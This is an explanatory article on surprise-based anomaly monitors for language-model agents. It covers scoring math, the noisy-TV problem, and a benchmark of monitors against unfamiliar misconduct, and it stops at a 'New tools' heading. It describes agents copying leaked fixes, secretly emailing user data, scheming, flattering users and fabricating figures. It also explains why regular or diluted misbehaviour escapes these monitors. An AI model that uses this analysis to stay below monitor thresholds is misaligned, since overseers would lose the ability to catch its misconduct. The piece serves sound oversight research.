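# Do surprise-based monitors of AI agents detect misbehaviour or only what they model poorly?

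## What is a surprise-based monitor, and what is it meant to catch?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as running a command, querying a database or sending an email, and reading each result before choosing the next action. Organisations let agents work for long stretches without a person watching each step, so they look for automatic ways to notice when one goes wrong. One of these is a surprise-based monitor, which learns what an agent normally does and raises an alarm when it gives an event a low probability or predicts it badly. The idea comes from anomaly detection, which has long been used against fraud and network intrusion but has only recently been applied to language-model agents. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, searched the literature up to September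 2026 and found eleven works on detecting compromised or anomalous behaviour in agents' records. Only some of those detectors learn from normal behaviour alone.

### From the agent's record to an alarm

A surprise-based monitor works from a log of what the agent did. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this log as the task followed by three entries for every step: the agent's written reasoning, the action it took (usually a call to a software tool) and the observation (what the tool returned). *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses a clinic assistant as a test case. A patient writes that an ankle hurts. The agent calls a tool that picks out the symptom, calls another that matches symptoms to departments, gets back "orthopaedics", and fetches that department's checklist. Each call and each reply is an entry in the log.

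Few monitors read all of this, and a monitor's score can depend only on what it reads. Abbasi and colleagues' detectors use the tool's name, its arguments and the observation, but not the reasoning. TraceAegis reads only the traffic between agent and tools, because a company that deploys an agent often cannot access its prompts or reasoning. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) reduces each step to between 43 and 60 numbers, which encode the text of the output, how uncertain the agent's model was about its own words, and facts such as which tool it called and how long the call took.

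Dubey's basic monitor, for example, can be built without any failed runs. Dubey collects runs that went well and fits a small network to predict the next step's numbers from the steps before it. On a new run, the monitor compares each prediction with what then happened and divides the error by its usual size on healthy runs. An agent that drifts slowly stays predictable from one step to the next, so the monitor also keeps a running total of small excesses. To set the threshold, Dubey takes healthy runs not used in the fitting (a calibration set), notes each run's highest score, and places the threshold so that only a chosen share of them, say 5%, would trigger an alarm.

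Microsoft offers a commercial monitor of this kind in its Entra ID Protection service. It establishes a baseline of an agent's normal activity and flags, among other things, a sudden rise in sign-ins or "unfamiliar resource access", where an agent targets resources it does not usually use. An administrator who investigates an alert can confirm that the agent is compromised, mark it as safe, or dismiss the alert as a "benign true positive", meaning that the agent's behaviour was unusual but harmless.

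The builder of such a monitor can choose its false-alarm rate but not the share of misbehaviour it catches. As Dietterich (2021) explains in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, a builder needs only the scores of normal cases to hold false alarms to 5%, but needs the scores of abnormal cases to ensure that the monitor detects 95% of them. A builder with a good sample of abnormal cases would have less need for this kind of monitor. The false-alarm rate also holds only while new normal cases resemble the ones used for calibration.

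### The scores

The most basic score is surprisal. For an event $x$ to which the monitor gave probability $P(x)$,

$$A(x) = -\log P(x)$$

With natural logarithms, an event with probability one half scores 0.69 and one with probability one in a thousand scores 6.9. $P$ is the monitor's estimate of the probability, so an error in that estimate changes the score just as real rarity does.

Perplexity extends this to a whole text. For a text of $n$ tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process), it is the exponential of the average surprisal per token:

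$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, train a language model to predict safe conversations and treat high perplexity on a new conversation as a sign that the conversation is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning drawn from a different distribution than the training data. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as unsure of each token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

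When the record is a list of numbers, a monitor can use prediction error, $\|x_{t+1} - \hat{x}_{t+1}\|$, the distance between the observed step and the forecast $\hat{x}_{t+1}$. A related measure is reconstruction error. A network called an autoencoder compresses its input with an encoder $E$ and restores it with a decoder $D$, and the score is $\|x - D(E(x))\|$. The network is trained only on normal cases, so it should restore unusual ones badly. Dietterich gives an early example, a self-driving van of 1992 whose network predicted the steering angle and also reproduced the camera image. A poor reproduction suggested that the steering angle was not to be trusted. The error was therefore a warning about the van's own network, whereas users of agent monitors read it as a warning about the agent.

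Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the centre $\mu$ of the training data, scaled by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the data vary in each direction and which features rise and fall together:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

Dietterich gives an example with 100 points drawn from a two-dimensional normal distribution whose coordinates tend to rise together. The point (3, −2) is about one standard deviation above the centre on the first coordinate and two below it on the second. Neither value is unusual alone, but the combination is rare, so the point's Mahalanobis distance from the centre is about 3.8. Its surprisal is 9.6, compared with 2.2 at the centre. Under a normal distribution, distance and surprisal always rank points in the same order, because surprisal is half the squared distance plus a constant.

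### Counting the errors

Suppose that a monitor reads 1,000 runs, 20 of them harmful, with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless runs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All runs | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful runs that the monitor flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are harmful, 16 of 65, or about 25%. So about three in four alarms are false, even though the monitor flags only 5% of harmless runs.

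Precision depends on how common harm is. If $\pi$ is the share of harmful runs,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{recall}}{\pi \cdot \text{recall} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

If 500 of the thousand runs were harmful instead of 20, the same monitor's precision would be 94%. Researchers also report the AUROC, the chance that a random harmful run scores above a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold or the share of harmful runs, so, as Abbasi and colleagues stress, a monitor with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alerts.

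### Why not simply train a classifier, or ask a language model?

The usual alternative is a guard model, a classifier trained on labelled examples to say whether a conversation or action is unsafe. Its weakness is whatever the labels leave out. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that manages a to-do list. In the training data every tool call succeeds, and the labels mark such conversations as safe. Then a call fails, the assistant tells the user that it worked, and the guard model passes the conversation as one more safe tool call. An OOD detector has a chance here, because a failed call is unlike anything in the training data. (It is only a chance: the detectors that Feng and colleagues tested caught few cases of this kind.)

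The other alternative is to prompt a general language model to judge the transcript. AlignmentCheck, one of the released monitors that Abbasi and colleagues examine, gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and prompts it to judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. Such a judge needs no training on misbehaviour either, but it can miss problems it has not been told to look for. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a test in which agents must repair known faults in software projects. Some agents ran a command that lists a project's history, found the official repair there, and copied it. When Zhong and colleagues showed such an action to Claude Opus 4.6, it rated the action as "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after reading a report of the exploit.

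Their own tool, Hodoscope, compares groups of runs and shows a human reviewer which kinds of action one group takes much more often than the others. It led them to an unreported leak of the same sort in another coding test, Commit0. After the maintainers closed the leak, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. This is good evidence that examining unusual actions can help a person find misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. The evidence for an automatic alarm is weaker, because the reviewer still has to judge what Hodoscope finds, and Zhong and colleagues caution that many distinctive patterns are legitimate differences in strategy.

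Dubey's monitor is also faster than a judge, taking under a millisecond per step, while a judge requires a full run of a language model. The two miss different things. On one set of runs, Dubey found that a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge caught every case in which the agent drifted off its goal but only 18% of the cases in which corrupted material had entered its context. The monitor caught all of the corrupted-context cases.

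The label "anomaly detection" does not reliably indicate what kind of system a monitor is. TrajAD uses the label, but its detector is similar to a guard model because Liu, Zhang and colleagues train it on about 57,000 records, roughly half of which contain errors that were inserted and marked.

### Two monitors built on normal behaviour

In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) trained an autoencoder on 5,752 ordinary agent plans to reconstruct each plan's sequence of steps and to place each plan close to its task. To test it, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into good plans, such as closing the music app in the middle of a music search. On two datasets of this kind, Trajectory Guard reached F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.88 and 0.94. It took 32 milliseconds per plan, while the language-model judges took 557 or more. The network learned only from normal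 plans, but Advani used synthetic anomalies to choose the threshold, so the monitor still depended on examples of what it was meant to catch. Precision also dropped on plans of more than ten steps. The network compresses every plan into a summary of fixed size, and a long plan does not fit, so the monitor's limited capacity can cause an alarm even when the plan is valid.

TraceAegis learns rules instead of a numerical score. It works out from normal records which tools come before which, cuts the records into short recurring units, and has a language model summarise the conditions under which each unit occurs, such as knee pain or arm pain leading to orthopaedics. It counts a new record as abnormal if the record contains a unit it has not seen, or a familiar unit under the wrong conditions. In the clinic test, with DeepSeek-V3 as the underlying language model, TraceAegis caught 141 of 150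 cases that its designers call "unseen and malicious" and 148 of 150 "seen but abnormal" ones. DeepSeek-V3 on its own caught 120 and 113. The result on "seen but abnormal" cases is more impressive, because the order of the tool calls in them was familiar. But the benchmark of Liu, Ruan and colleagues has no category for unseen and harmless sequences, which would show whether the system responds to malice or to novelty.

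### From surprising to suspicious

All these systems rely on an inference from "surprising" to "suspicious". Dietterich's *Anomaly Detection in Machine Learning and Computer Vision* defines an anomaly as a data point that comes from a different process than the normal data do, such as a sensor failure, a fraud or a cyber-attack. A detector cannot observe the process, so it looks for points far from most of the data, on the grounds that anomalies are rare. An alarm therefore means only that a record is unlike earlier records. To treat it as evidence against the agent, a reviewer has to assume that something other than normal working produced the record and that the difference matters.

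The inference can fail when the monitor raises an alarm over benign novelty, which is harmless behaviour of a kind that the training data lacked. Dietterich calls this "nuisance novelty", an anomaly that is real but irrelevant to the task, like a changed background in a photograph. Dubey applied a monitor fitted to an agent built on one language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, to an agent built on another, Llama 3.1 8B, with matching tasks and tools. The monitor flagged 75% of the healthy runs because it had no model of the new agent, and its AUROC was 0.53, close to guessing. After it was refitted on healthy runs of the new agent, its AUROC rose to 0.885.

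The monitor can also miss a deviation, which is behaviour that departs from what the agent was meant to do, because a deviation need not look unusual. Programmers list a project's history every day, so a monitor trained on ordinary coding sessions would probably not find that command surprising, whatever the agent then did with the result. Dubey's agents sometimes reported a figure that no tool had given them. The monitors caught one of three runs in which this happened unprovoked, and in the run that Dubey plots, the score stays flat throughout. Lowering the threshold would not help much with a run like that, because its score lies among those of healthy runs. A check that compares the agent's figures with the tool results it received caught all 26 fabrications that Dubey provoked, and it needs no model of normal behaviour.

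## What makes a surprise score go up?

Dubey's monitor flagged most healthy runs of an agent it had no model of, and it missed fabricated figures in runs of an agent it modelled well. A short piece of algebra explains both errors.

### Splitting the average

Take an agent in a particular situation, such as halfway through sorting a folder of files. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that it takes action $x$ next if it is behaving normally. The monitor does not know $q$. It has an estimate, $p$, and scores each action as $-\log p(x)$. Over many normal actions, the average score is

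$$\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{1}{p(x)} \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{1}{q(x)}}_{H(q)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)}$$

This works because $1/p(x)$ equals $1/q(x)$ times $q(x)/p(x)$, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum.

$H(q)$ is the entropy of the agent's behaviour, which is the average surprisal for a monitor that knew $q$ exactly. It is high when the agent has many reasonable next moves, and training the monitor better cannot lower it. $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra surprisal that comes from the monitor's own errors. It is zero if $p$ equals $q$ and positive otherwise. A reviewer who reads the score sees only the sum of the two terms. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) applies this standard identity to a model of molecules and calls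 the two parts an intrinsic term and a mismatch term.

Now suppose that the agent misbehaves and chooses its actions with probabilities $r(x)$. By the same algebra its average score is $H(r) + \mathrm{KL}(r\|p)$. Misbehaviour therefore scores higher than normal work, on average, only if

$$H(r) + \mathrm{KL}(r\|p) \;>\; H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$$

This inequality may not hold. The right side can be large because normal work is varied or because the monitor models it badly. The left side can be small because the misbehaving agent is very regular and takes actions to which the monitor assigns high probability. A perfect monitor, with $p = q$, removes only the last term, and the condition becomes $\mathrm{KL}(r\|q) > H(q) - H(r)$. If the misbehaving agent is more regular than the normal one, its divergence from normal behaviour has to exceed the drop in entropy.

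*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) applied this analysis to OOD detection to explain why image models can give higher probability to simple images of an unfamiliar kind than to images of the kind they were trained on. It also used Chebyshev's inequality to extend the analysis from averages to individual cases. Suppose that abnormal cases score lower than normal ones by $\mu$ on average, and let $\sigma^2$ be the sum of the variances of the two sets of scores. Then a random abnormal case scores below a random normal one with probability at least $1 - \sigma^2/\mu^2$. If $\mu$ is three times $\sigma$, this probability is at least 8/9 (about 89%), so the AUROC is at most 1/9 (about 0.11), far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

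### A worked example in bits

Surprisal is in bits when the logarithm is base 2, and it rises by one bit each time the probability halves. Suppose one monitor watches an agent do three jobs.

In a routine file task, the normal agent reads a file 97% of the time, writes one 2% of the time and deletes one, usually a temporary file, 1% of the time. The monitor has learned these figures exactly, so its average score of 0.22 bits is all entropy. If the agent deletes a customer's records, that step scores $-\log_2 0.01$, or 6.64 bits.

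In a search task, the normal agent picks among 64 equally likely queries. The monitor has learned these probabilities, so it gives each query a surprise score of 6 bits. One query looks up staff salaries. This is fine when a payroll clerk has asked for them and harmful when the agent is collecting them to leak, but the query scores 6 bits in both cases.

The last job involves a calendar tool that the company approved a week ago. The normal agent now calls it 90% of the time and reads a file the other 10%. The monitor learned from older logs, so it gives a call to the tool a probability of 0.001 and a file read a probability of 0.5. Each call scores 9.97 bits and each read scores 1, for an average of 9.07. Only 0.47 bits of that average are entropy, because the agent's behaviour is quite regular, and the other 8.60 are the monitor's error.

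| Task | Action | Monitor's probability | Surprisal (bits) | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Read | 0.97 | 0.04 | No |
| Files | Write | 0.02 | 5.64 | No |
| Files | Delete customer records | 0.01 | 6.64 | Yes |
| Search | Any ordinary query | 1/64 | 6.00 | No |
| Search | Salary query, to leak | 1/64 | 6.00 | Yes |
| New tool | Read | 0.5 | 1.00 | No |
| New tool | Call the calendar tool | 0.001 | 9.97 | No |

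A threshold must be at or below 6.64 bits to flag the deletion, but it then also flags every call to the calendar tool. A threshold of 8 bits is worse than none, because it misses the deletion and raises only false alarms. In the search task, a threshold at or below 6 bits flags all 64 queries and a higher one flags none, so no threshold picks out the harmful query.

Averaging surprise over a whole run, as perplexity does, makes the problem worse. A file run with 19 reads and one harmful deletion averages 0.37 bits per step, while every harmless search run averages 6 bits.

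Entropy and divergence can also offset each other, as in the search task. An agent that sends the salary query every time has zero entropy and a divergence of 6 bits from the monitor's estimate, while the normal agent has 6 bits of entropy and no divergence. Both total 6 bits, although counting repeated queries would expose the first agent. Misbehaviour can even score lower than normal work. If an agent in the file task only reads files it should not read, and the monitor records only the type of action, each step scores 0.04 bits, compared with an average of 0.22 for normal work.

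### Entropy in real agents' work

The numbers in that example are invented, but the entropy of real agents' text does vary with what they are doing. In *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*, Dong, Mao and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of agents' own next-token probabilities, so their results include no monitor error. Entropy rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool reply, and it rose more after search results than after Python output. They attribute this difference to search returning informative text, while Python mostly returns fixed numbers. Even a perfect monitor would therefore tend to score harmless text higher just after a search.

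It is less clear whether bad behaviour is more or less random than good behaviour. The available measurements concern mistakes rather than misconduct, and their results are mixed. *AlphaDiana* (2026) compares correct and wrong runs of one model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, on the same benchmark under different harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). Under OpenCode, the wrong runs included a long tail with low entropy. Under ZeroClaw, wrong runs had higher entropy than correct ones. A monitor tuned to one harness could therefore rate correct runs as more suspect than wrong ones under the other.

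*How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (Grotov and Malykh, 2026) used a small language model to score every token that a coding agent wrote. In steps whose commands failed, the small model was more uncertain about the agent's reasoning but less uncertain about the command itself than in steps whose commands ran. These two effects partly cancel when the scores are pooled. Scoring reasoning and commands separately raised the AUROC by five to six points.

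Their experiments also give a rough idea of how much the monitor's own error matters. Training the small model on past output from the agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B, raised its AUROC for predicting failed commands from 0.61 to 0.77. The same trained model reached only 0.69 on a different agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a version trained on Claude's output reached 0.76. An earlier method that reads the agent's own probabilities, so that $p$ equals $q$, reached 0.82 on the Qwen agent. So even without any monitor error, about one in five pairs of a failed and a successful command came out in the wrong order. All these systems feed their scores into a classifier fitted to labelled successes and failures. A pure surprise-based monitor has no such classifier, so these results probably overstate how well it would do.

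### Two kinds of uncertainty

The two terms in the decomposition correspond to aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the process itself, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the observer's lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) surveys this distinction. The 6 bits in the search task are aleatoric, and the 8.60 bits of monitor error over the calendar tool are epistemic.

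The usual way to tell them apart is to ask whether more data would help, but the answer depends on which data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example with a hidden coin and two settings. In the first setting, each observation is a fresh coin flip unrelated to the hidden coin, while in the second, the observation reveals the hidden coin. An observer who collects data only in the first setting stays completely uncertain about the second, even though a single observation there would remove the uncertainty. The calendar tool is a similar case. Ten times as many logs from before its approval would not change the monitor's estimate, but a few days of logs from afterwards would correct it. Young also shows that if only a small share $\eta$ of the data comes from the informative setting, a sample much smaller than $1/\eta$ is almost useless. A monitor would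 therefore need roughly 100,000 logged steps to learn much about a normal situation that arises once in 100,000.

The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on how they are defined. Suppose a monitor's model is too simple for the behaviour it has to predict. Some researchers count the leftover error as aleatoric, because no amount of data removes it from that model, while others count it as epistemic, because a richer model would remove it (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, *Position*, 2025). The two are also hard to estimate separately. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments on image classifiers and other models in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

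Even a perfect split between noise and novelty would not pick out misbehaviour. *Mutual Information Surprise* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a dartboard on which every point is equally likely to be hit. Each throw has high surprisal, but an observer who fully understands the board learns nothing from the throw. Bayesian surprise instead measures how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs. It would be zero for these throws and for all 64 search queries, including the harmful one, but high for the first calls to the harmless calendar tool. It removes the noise and keeps the novelty, which is useful for learning but does little to help a reviewer find misconduct.

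### The noisy TV

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, ran into the same difficulty decades earlier. To make an agent explore, they rewarded it for its own prediction errors, because they expected errors to be largest in places it had not yet learned about. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) traces both this idea and its main flaw to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work. In what is called the noisy-TV problem, an agent that comes across a television showing static can never predict the next frame, so it keeps earning reward and stays there. Leaves moving in a breeze would have the same effect, according to *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017).

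Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested the thought experiment in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. The agents' reward was surprisal. Burda and colleagues point out that with a perfect model, the expected value of this reward is the entropy of what happens next, the $H$ term above. They add that a poor learning algorithm, too limited a model or an incomplete view of the world can cause "exactly the same problem" even when nothing is truly random.

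*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) tested agents on a grid of 900 cells, each of which displays a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Cells in the left half always display the same pattern, and cells in the right half display a new random one at every visit. An agent rewarded with its raw prediction error stopped visiting the left half within a few thousand steps. After 35,000 steps, its average error on the left-half patterns was 7.11, about the same as the 7.07 that a model would get by learning nothing and guessing one half for every pixel. An agent that moved at random had an average error of 2.35, and one that used the paper's own method, which subtracts an estimate of the unavoidable error, had 1.86.

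Monitors that use prediction error have the same problem. Like Mahalanobis distance, prediction error ranks events in the same order as surprisal does under a normal distribution with fixed variance. Mavor-Parker and colleagues split expected squared error into noise (randomness in the outcome), bias (systematic error in the model) and variance (error that depends on the particular data the model was trained on). Like an agent, a monitor observes only the total of the three.

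*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four causes of high prediction error: too few similar training examples, a random outcome, a model that is too simple or lacks necessary information, and training that fails to find the best fit. Misbehaviour is not on the list, and it raises the error mainly when it is also unlike the training examples.

When noise raises a monitor's surprise score, reviewers waste time on it, as a curious agent would. Automatically separating noise from what the model has not yet learned remains difficult. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) notes that most methods need either strong assumptions about the environment or a lot of data. Some detectors, however, try to work around the entropy term, for example by perturbing inputs (*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, 2026).

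### When surprise does track deviation

The score works for the file deletion because normal behaviour is regular, and the monitor has learned it accurately and assigns the harmful action a low probability. The deletion therefore scores 6.64 bits, against an average of 0.22. In the ideal case, a normal agent would never take the harmful action, so a perfect monitor would give it zero probability and infinite surprisal. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem note that image models do not do this for pictures from outside their training distribution, which suggests that imperfect fit is part of the problem with those models.

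A large gap between the average normal and abnormal scores is not enough to separate the two if the scores vary widely. If abnormal cases score higher by $\mu$ on average, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees an AUROC of at least $1 - \sigma^2/\mu^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the difference between a randomly chosen abnormal score and a randomly chosen normal one. Pooling different kinds of work increases this variance. The deletion stands out among file operations, but if half of the agent's steps are searches at 6 bits each, it scores higher than only about half of the normal steps. A separate threshold for each kind of work would help if the monitor can identify the kind of work.

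Entropy also depends on what the monitor reads, and reading more lowers it. Suppose the user in the search task asked for a supplier's phone number, and only four of the 64 queries make sense for that request. A monitor that reads the request might give each of the other 60 a probability of 0.001 and divide the rest equally among the four. The sensible queries then score about 2.1 bits and the salary query 9.97, so any threshold between those values catches the salary query. But reading more can also raise the monitor's error, because the monitor now has to learn what is normal for each kind of request from fewer examples of each.

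More context also helps only if the misbehaviour leaves a trace in it. If everything the monitor reads is what a normal agent would have produced, then $r$ equals $q$, and the two sides of the inequality are equal for every $p$.

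## Do monitors of language-model agents flag unfamiliar but harmless work?

In the worked example, the monitor scored calls to a harmless calendar tool higher than the deletion of a customer's records, because it had learned from older logs. Testing whether monitors built on real language models make this mistake means giving them harmless material of a kind missing from their training data and counting the alarms. Feng and colleagues ran such a test as part of Misalignment Out Of Distribution (MOOD), a benchmark they published in May 2026. Most of MOOD instead measures how often monitors miss unfamiliar kinds of misconduct.

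### Seven kinds of unfamiliar misconduct

Misconduct that is new to an existing guard model is hard to find, because developers train these models on very large collections of known failures. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own monitors on a narrow set of conversations. They took user prompts from a public collection, had a language model answer them with varying degrees of harmful intent, and had another model rate the harm in each answer. This gave them 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. They built every monitor from a pretrained language model, these conversations and a general set of instruction-following examples.

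They then tested the monitors on seven kinds of failure that they had kept out of the training data:

- Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, for instance by writing the request in a cipher.
- False claims about tools, such as telling the user that a failed call worked.
- Hidden tool calls. In one conversation the user asks whether 17 is prime, and the assistant also sends the user's data out by email without mentioning it.
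- Code with security holes.
- Scheming, in which the assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful goal and a plan to avoid detection.
- Extreme sycophancy, such as praising a user's brilliance for asking about spark plugs.
- Controlling replies, which subtly steer the user towards harmful behaviour.

In the last three, the user's prompt is of a familiar kind and only the reply is new. To check for leaks, the researchers had a language model search samples of the labelled training data for each of the seven properties. It reported matches in under 3% of conversations for six properties and in 7.8% for controlling replies. The researchers attribute most of these matches to the model's mistakes.

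Each monitor gives a conversation a score, and the alarm threshold is the score that only 1% of familiar, safe conversations exceed. The researchers combined the guard model with an OOD detector by adding the two scores,

$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

They chose the largest weight $\lambda$ that did not lower recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so the unfamiliar failures had no influence on it. They tried two surprise scores as $S_{\text{OOD}}$. One is the perplexity of the conversation under a model trained to predict safe ones. The other is the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's internal activations from those it produces on safe training conversations. These are the results with Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model:

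| | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Recall: false claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Recall: hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Recall: insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Recall: scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Recall: extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
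| Recall: controlling replies | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Recall: familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| **Average of the eight recalls** | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| **False alarms: harmless Swahili** | 0.0% | 10.9% | 98.4% | 97.8% |

The researchers' average covers eight sets because it includes the familiar unsafe conversations. Over the seven unfamiliar failures alone, adding both surprise scores raised average recall from 31.3% to 39.2%, leaving about 60% unflagged. The gain also depends on the model and the threshold. With Qwen2.5 32B, the eight-set average rose from 36.0% to 43.5%, but with Gemma 2 27B it rose only from 40.4% to 40.8%. With Gemma 2 9B and a stricter threshold of 0.5% false alarms, it rose from 33.7% to 35.5%. The best argument for the method is that it can allow a much smaller model to be used. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen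 model with both scores added averaged 36.7%, slightly more than a 32-billion-parameter guard model without them.

Labelling more kinds of misconduct is an alternative, but it worked unevenly. The researchers also trained the Gemma 2 9B guard model on six of the seven failures and tested it on the seventh. It caught 81.6% of cases when the seventh was scheming, but 1.9% when it was insecure code.

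### Harmless conversations in Swahili

The last row of the table comes from 500 safe conversations that Feng and colleagues machine-translated into Swahili. The originals came from the familiar test set, so only the language was new. The guard model combined with Mahalanobis distance flagged 492 of them (98.4%), a higher rate than for any of the seven kinds of misconduct or for the familiar unsafe conversations (91.3%).

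Perplexity produced far fewer false alarms, 10.9%, which is surprising for a score meant to measure how unexpected a text is. The paper does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that Gemma's pretraining data included some Swahili, so the model could still predict it fairly well. The guard model's activations, in contrast, come from a network tuned to separate safe from unsafe conversations in the narrow training set. The weight $\lambda$ also limits how much a high perplexity can add to the combined score.

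The researchers then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data from which they computed the Mahalanobis distance. False alarms fell to 7.6%, and average recall over the eight sets stayed at 44.8%. It may seem odd that 20 examples among tens of thousands can do this, but a simplified calculation shows how. Suppose that $n$ training conversations have a small variance $\sigma^2$ along the direction that separates Swahili from English in the model's activations, and that Swahili conversations lie at a distance $D$ along it. Their squared Mahalanobis distance in that direction is $D^2/\sigma^2$, which can be huge. Adding $m$ of them to the training data raises the variance to roughly $\sigma^2 + mD^2/n$, so the squared distance becomes

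$$\frac{D^2}{\sigma^2 + mD^2/n} \;<\; \frac{n}{m}$$

Swahili can now add at most $n/m$ to the squared distance, however strange it was to begin with. If $n$ were 40,000, 20 examples would cap the addition at 2,000. Feng and colleagues report typical distances of 50 to 100, or 2,500 to 10,000 when squared, so an addition of that size would no longer dominate the total.

By the same calculation, the remedy could make harmful Swahili conversations harder to detect. The cap applies to a direction, so it lowers the score of anything written in Swahili, including a harmful conversation. Nobody knows whether recall on harmful Swahili conversations fell when the false alarms did, because MOOD's Swahili set contains only harmless ones. The recall that stayed constant at 44.8% is an average over the seven failure sets and the familiar unsafe conversations, and none of these eight sets consists of Swahili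 conversations.

The guard model's 0.0% is ambiguous for the same reason, because a model would score zero on this test whether it understood Swahili or never reacted to it. MOOD includes 784 familiar unsafe conversations, of which the guard model catches 90.8% in English. Translating those into Swahili and running the monitors on them, before and after the 20 additions, would settle both questions.

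Feng and colleagues argue that developers can easily remove false alarms of this kind once they have verified that the flagged material is harmless. The result supports this for a single language. But someone has to verify each new kind of work, and until they do, a monitor with a nominal false-alarm rate of 1% may flag nearly all of it.

### Why perplexity missed the lies about tools

Adding perplexity made the monitor worse at catching both kinds of deception about tools. Recall on hidden tool calls fell from 2.8% to 0.1%. Feng and colleagues looked at the perplexity of individual tokens to find out why. Flattering words throughout a sycophantic reply made many of its tokens somewhat improbable. In a conversation where the user asked for a pizza and the assistant called a mortgage calculator, only a few tokens stood out as improbable. Because the score averages over the whole conversation,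 including the long description of the available tools, those few tokens barely changed it.

In an invented example, a 400-token conversation normally has an average surprisal of 2 per token, which gives a perplexity of 7.4. If ten tokens of a suspicious tool call have a surprisal of 8 each, the average rises to 2.15 and the perplexity to 8.6. If instead 150 tokens of mild flattery have a surprisal of 3 each, the average rises to about 2.38 and the perplexity to 10.8. The flattery raises the perplexity more, even though each of its tokens is much less surprising than those in the tool call.

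Another problem, besides averaging, is that an assistant falsely reporting success writes the same sentence that follows a tool call in many ordinary conversations. A model that predicts text well would assign that sentence a high probability unless it had also learned that assistants report errors when they occur.

The Mahalanobis score had somewhat better recall on hidden tool calls, at 8.5%. It uses the activations at the last token, where the guard model combines the information for its verdict on the whole conversation. When the researchers averaged the activations over all tokens instead, recall on hidden calls dropped to 1.3%, which fits the dilution explanation. But taking the largest value of each activation, which should preserve a brief spike, gave only 0.1%. The researchers suggest that the last token works best because they trained the classifier at that position.

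In their plots of the activations, familiar conversations lie mostly along one line, with safe ones towards one end and unsafe ones towards the other. Sycophantic and controlling replies also fall near that line, so the detector does not rate them as very unusual. A network trained to separate safe from unsafe conversations may discard differences that did not matter for that task, and a distance computed from its activations cannot recover them.

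### New tools

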